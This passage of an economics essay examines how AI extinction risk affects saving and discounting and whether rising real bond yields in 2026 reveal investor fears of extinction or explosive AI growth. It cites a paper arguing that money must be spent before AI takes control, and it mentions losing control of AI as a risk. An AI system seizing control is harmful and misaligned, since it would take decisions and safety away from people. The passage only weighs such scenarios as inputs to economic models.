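| 2% | $140 | 25.0 | 8.3 |
| 5% | $30 | 14.3 | 7.9 |

As the yearly extinction risk rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent, people have less reason to save but more than five times as much reason to halve the risk. The gain from halving it starts to fall only when the yearly risk passes about 2.8 per cent, or about 94 per cent per century. In Growiec and Prettner's model, extinction and death are the only reasons to discount, so the gain would fall with any rise in risk. Even in that model, as in Thorstad's, removing a fixed share of a single year's risk is worth about the same at any level of risk.

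Growiec and Prettner make an exception for cases in which people believe that a measure will lower the risk. That exception covers every programme worth funding, so their result applies mainly to people who expect extinction and trust no remedy. Those people may well stop investing. Their paper *The Economics of p(doom)* puts more weight on the direct value of lowering the risk, and argues that the money must be spent before AI takes control.

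The effect of extinction risk on ordinary impatience may also be small. In a review of experiments, adults discounted the future by an average of 33 per cent a year, so another percentage point for extinction would be barely noticeable.

### What interest rates can reveal

If investors expected AI to transform the economy or kill everyone, they should already be saving less. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that either belief would raise real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer have less need to save, and people who expect to be dead have no use for savings. Lenders then have to offer more to attract money. Adding the yearly risk of extinction *h* to the usual formula gives

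$$r=\rho+h+\gamma g$$

where *g* is again growth in consumption per person. With a ρ of 1 per cent and a γ of 1, growth of 1 per cent gives a rate of 2 per cent, and growth of 30 per cent gives 31 per cent.

Bond yields can't show whether investors expect extinction or very fast growth, because both would raise interest rates by similar amounts. If the ten-year rate started at 2 per cent, a 10 per cent chance of extinction within the decade would raise it to about 3.1 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance of 30 per cent annual growth throughout the decade would raise it to about 3.0 per cent.

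When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made this argument in a forum post, real rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or the market was badly wrong. But the real yield on ten-year US government bonds has since risen, from 2.04 per cent in May 2026 to 2.64 per cent in September, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). By 19 November it was 2.89 per cent, according to the German article *US-Anleihen* (2026).

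If fear of extinction explained the whole rise since May, investors would have raised their estimate of the chance of extinction within ten years by about 8 percentage points. There are more ordinary explanations. Reuters' *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, more than double the total for all of 2025, while governments were also borrowing heavily. Lenders want higher rates to buy so much debt, whatever they think about superintelligence.

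Morningstar (2026), in *What’s Actually Driving Bond Yields Higher*, attributes higher bond yields mainly to a strong economy, helped by AI spending, and expects yields to fall by 2029. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits, because long-term yields hardly moved when investors sold AI shares in early November. That small move is also some evidence against reading the yields as a forecast of explosive growth.

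News about AI doesn't reliably push interest rates up. Lustig, Kung and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, describe a study of 17 releases of leading AI models which found that real yields fell afterwards, possibly because the models disappointed investors. PIMCO, an investment company, suggests that AI could also lower rates for a while by leading people to save as a precaution and by improving the outlook for government finances. Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI have a good reason to save, even if they also think AI might kill them.

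Growth also might not raise rates as much as the formula implies. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth can take different forms. If AI brings new goods that people value highly, such as cures for ageing, an extra dollar could stay valuable even to the rich. Chow and colleagues accept this, but point out that the prospect of extinction would still raise rates.

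Most published estimates of extinction risk are too low to have a visible effect on interest rates. The tournament superforecasters' estimate of a 1 per cent chance by 2100 would add about 0.013 percentage points to the yearly interest rate, less than bond yields often move in a day. Traders also have little reason to correct a market that ignores the danger. Someone who borrows heavily because they expect the world to end has to repay the loan if it doesn't, and gains only some earlier spending if it does. A bet that rates will rise pays only if other investors become frightened while there is still time to collect. In September, GlobalCapital told bond investors to worry about inflation, recession and government debt rather than losing control of AI.
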